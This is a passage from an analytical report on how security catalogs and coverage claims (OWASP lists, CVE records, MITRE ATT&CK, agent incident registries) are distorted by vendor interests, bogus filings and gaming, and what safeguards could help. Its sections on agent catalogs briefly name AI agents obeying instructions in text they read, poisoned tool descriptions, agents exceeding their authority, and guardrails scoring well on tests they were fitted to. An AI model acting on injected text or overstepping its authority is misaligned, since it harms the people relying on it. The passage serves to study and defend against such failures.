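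Part of A7 therefore came back, since companies detect attacks through logging and monitoring. The entry had looked like a sales pitch when a vendor's founder proposed it, but it was much easier to accept after hundreds of practitioners had voted for it. Under the new process, a single company could no longer easily decide what went on the list, though commercial interests remained. Van der Stock worked for Synopsys, which also contributed data, and OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Acknowledgements* (2017) still listed Contrast and Aspect among the contributors.

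Nobody proved that Williams proposed A7 to sell a product, but the dispute is good evidence that an apparent conflict of interest can damage a list's credibility even if the people involved act in good faith.

### Inflated vulnerability records

People can also distort a catalog without changing its entries, by filing bad reports under them. In a well-known case, someone anonymously filed CVE-2020-19909 against curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The report said that a very large value for the delay between download attempts caused a number to overflow. A user would have to enter this value, and curl would then probably wait for the wrong length of time. But the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, and other websites repeated the rating. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, objected in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023)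 that it was not a security problem.

Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE refused, saying there were "multiple perspectives" on whether the information was helpful, according to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023). LWN (2023) reported that NVD lowered the score to 3.3 and linked to Stenberg's objection, and that the record is now labeled "disputed". LWN also described a bogus record for the password manager KeePassXC that June. Filing such a record takes little effort, but the project's volunteers have to notice it, investigate it and argue for a correction.

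Researchers can use CVE numbers to show what they have found, so they have an incentive to file as many as possible. The curl case doesn't prove that anyone filed a CVE for credit, because the curl project said it couldn't tell whether the cause was incompetence or malice, and an anonymous filer can't easily claim public credit.

Stenberg (2023) wrote on the curl mailing list that several people had told him the only effective defense was for curl to become a CVE Numbering Authority, which can issue CVE numbers for its own product. *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (Stenberg, 2023) describes a plan to try this despite the extra administration. The obvious drawback is that a maintainer could refuse to number real flaws. Stenberg acknowledged that many CVE records would never have existed if only maintainers could file them.

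Agent incident counts have the same problem. Suppose a catalog has 40 records of poisoned tool descriptions, and one researcher scans a public tool registry and files 60 more, raising the count to 100. If all 60 tools came from one template with a single faulty line, counting them as one flaw in 60 products would be more accurate.

A prolific source can also distort the figures even when nobody is gaming the catalog. One researcher's website did so in the Agent Incident Registry, though there is no evidence that anyone padded the records. Editors should publish totals with and without their largest source to show how much the results depend on it.

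### Coverage claims in security products

Companies often use MITRE's ATT&CK catalog to judge security products, and a vendor may say that its product covers a certain share of the catalog's techniques. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al., USENIX Security 2024) examined what such figures mean and found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing.

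The team collected the detection rules of three commercial products in October 2022. Each rule looks for a specific sign of an attack, such as a program deleting system logs, and the vendor labels the rule with one or more ATT&CK techniques. ATT&CK listed 191 techniques at the time, not counting sub-techniques. The team counted a technique as covered by a product if the product had at least one rule for it.

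| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
| Coverage by rules with high risk scores | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |
| Coverage by rules with high severity scores | 46% | No severity scores | 26% |

Counting only the rules that Splunk and Elastic themselves scored as high-risk cut their coverage by about half. Analysts may never get to the alerts from the other rules. A technique also counts only once toward coverage, no matter how many rules it has. Between 10 and 13 percent of techniques had just one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique.

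Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to find out why. For 21 of them, the suggested detection methods didn't work well, often because they would set off too many false alarms. Others happen where such a product can't detect them, as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages. A vendor could reach 100 percent coverage only by adding rules that are useless or harmful, so low coverage may reflect good judgment.

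The vendors also labeled the same threats differently. The team found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of these, no two products had a technique in common. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because one piece of malware can do many things and each product may look for a different behavior. But the team also found nearly identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk both watch for unusual uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels this as an attacker controlling the machine, and Splunk as an attacker stealing data. A buyer comparing coverage charts might see a gap in each product, even though both detect the same behavior.

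When the team presented these results to MITRE, one staff member argued that differences in labeling might be a good thing. That argument is reasonable if the labels help an experienced analyst understand an alert, but inconsistent labels are a poor basis for comparing products. MITRE warns users in its guidelines not to treat the techniques as a bingo card, but a company that assesses cyber risk told the team that its customers took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure".

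Those two figures can be far apart. Suppose a vendor advertises that its guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions and blocks harmful ones, covers nine of the ten entries in a catalog of agent failures. A customer tests it on the 200 failures its own agents had last year.

| Entry | Failures last year | Blocked in the test | Covered, according to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys instructions in text it reads | 120 | 24 | Yes |
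| Eight rarer entries combined | 40 | 26 | Yes, all eight |
| Agent exceeds its authority with no attacker | 40 | 0 | No |
| Total | 200 | 50 | Nine of ten entries |

The guardrail covers 90 percent of the entries but blocks only 25 percent of the failures. The vendor could raise coverage to 100 percent by adding one weak rule for the remaining entry, even if that rule never blocked anything. If the vendor instead doubled the number of failures the guardrail blocks under the most common entry, it would block 24 more failures, but coverage would stay at 90 percent.

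### Incentives around agent catalogs

The incentives to game agent catalogs are well documented, but there is no proven public case of it in the record discussed here.

Security companies pay for some of the work on catalogs. In September 2026, OWASP announced four new sponsors for the project that publishes its lists for language-model applications and agents. The announcement also promoted a directory of AI security products and quoted supporters, including the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents. He said that the high rank of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". Zenity may be right, since both the vote and the incident data supported that entry's rise, but it and many of the project's other backers would benefit if customers agreed.

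Vendors can most obviously influence OWASP's list for language-model applications by voting, because votes make up three-quarters of each score. In the invented ranking used earlier, risk A had a combined score of 80 and risk B had 77.5. Suppose the vote score is the average of everyone's ratings, and a tenth of the voters work for companies that sell protection against B. If each of them rates B 40 points higher than they otherwise would, B's average rises by 4 points and its combined score rises by 3 to 80.5, which puts it first. OWASP could check for this by publishing the ranking with and without the votes of people whose employers sell relevant products.

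Certification adds another incentive to game a catalog, because companies want requirements they can meet cheaply and certifiers want their standards to appear complete. A crosswalk to another catalog can give that impression, unless it also lists the gaps, as the one between AIUC-1 and OWASP's agentic list does. Microsoft warns that its taxonomy is not a compliance checklist, which also helps, but buyers and insurers can ignore the warning.

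Developers can also train and test a guardrail on the same published labels. This is normal and often useful, since a detector has to learn some set of categories, but it becomes a problem when the training and test cases also come from the same source. If a language model writes thousands of examples from a catalog's definitions, they may share phrases and plots that real failures lack. A guardrail can then score well on the test by recognizing how the examples are written, but miss an actual attack.

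AgentDoG2 built its test runs around chosen combinations of risk and failure, and Cisco designs its categories partly so that its detectors can apply them. Both choices have good technical reasons, and neither is evidence of inflated scores. But a high score from AgentDoG2 or Cisco would be more convincing if someone else had written the test cases.

### Why vendors should stay involved

Excluding vendors would remove most of the apparent conflicts of interest, but also much of the data and labor. In 2017, all 11 of the draft's main data sets came from companies that specialized in application security. Agent catalogs depend on companies at least as much. Microsoft's red team can attack Microsoft's products with access that outsiders rarely get, and companies that monitor agents see failures that never become public.

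Experts with commercial interests can also identify a problem before there are public data on it. OWASP added cross-site request forgery to its list in 2007 without any data. Van der Stock later estimated that nearly every application had the flaw then, compared with fewer than 5 percent in 2017. Much of the decline probably came from developers building defenses into common web frameworks, but the entry may have encouraged them. A strict rule against entries without data would have kept the flaw off the list.

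Waratek's proposal is a good starting point. Vendors can supply data, suggest entries and write drafts, but they shouldn't have the final decision on an entry that would help sell their products. This is harder when one company owns the catalog, as with Microsoft's or Cisco's. Those companies could ask outside reviewers to comment on each new entry, then publish all the comments, including the ones they reject.

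### Safeguards

**Each entry should disclose the interests behind it.** It should name the people who proposed and approved it, their employers, and any product those employers sell to address the failure. A general list of sponsors doesn't show who benefits from which entry. In OWASP's 2017 draft, a line about Contrast on the A7 page would have let readers weigh its interest when judging the entry. Anyone with such a product should stay out of the final vote on that entry. Editors should also ask, as OWASP now does, whether a small team could deal with the failure without buying anything.

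**Each entry and each count should come with evidence.** Readers should be able to open the cases behind an entry and see who reported them. Editors should merge reports that describe the same flaw, list disputed reports separately, and show how many independent sources the undisputed reports came from. If a product's maintainer disputes a report, someone with no stake in the product should decide whether it stands, because maintainers have an incentive to hide flaws. A deadline of perhaps 30 days for that decision would stop a bad report from circulating for years.

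Editors can keep some test cases secret by splitting a pool of real failures at random and publishing only half. Versions of the same incident should stay in the same half, or a guardrail could learn the answer to a secret case from a public one. Suppose a guardrail blocks 95 of 100 public cases but only 60 of 100 secret ones. The margin of error on this 35-point gap is about 10 points, and the random split makes it unlikely that the secret cases are much harder. The guardrail probably fits the public cases too closely.

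When test cases are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and a vendor can gradually work out what is in them by submitting its product repeatedly. The testers should limit the number of attempts and publish each secret set once they have replaced it.

**Vendors should report results for cases instead of headings.** The vendor in the earlier example should say that its guardrail blocked 24 of 120 failures in which an agent followed instructions in text it had read, and give similar figures for each of the other entries. It should also say how many harmless actions the guardrail blocked, since a product that blocks everything would stop every failure. If an entry has too few cases to test, the vendor should write "not tested" beside it, even if the product has a rule named after it.
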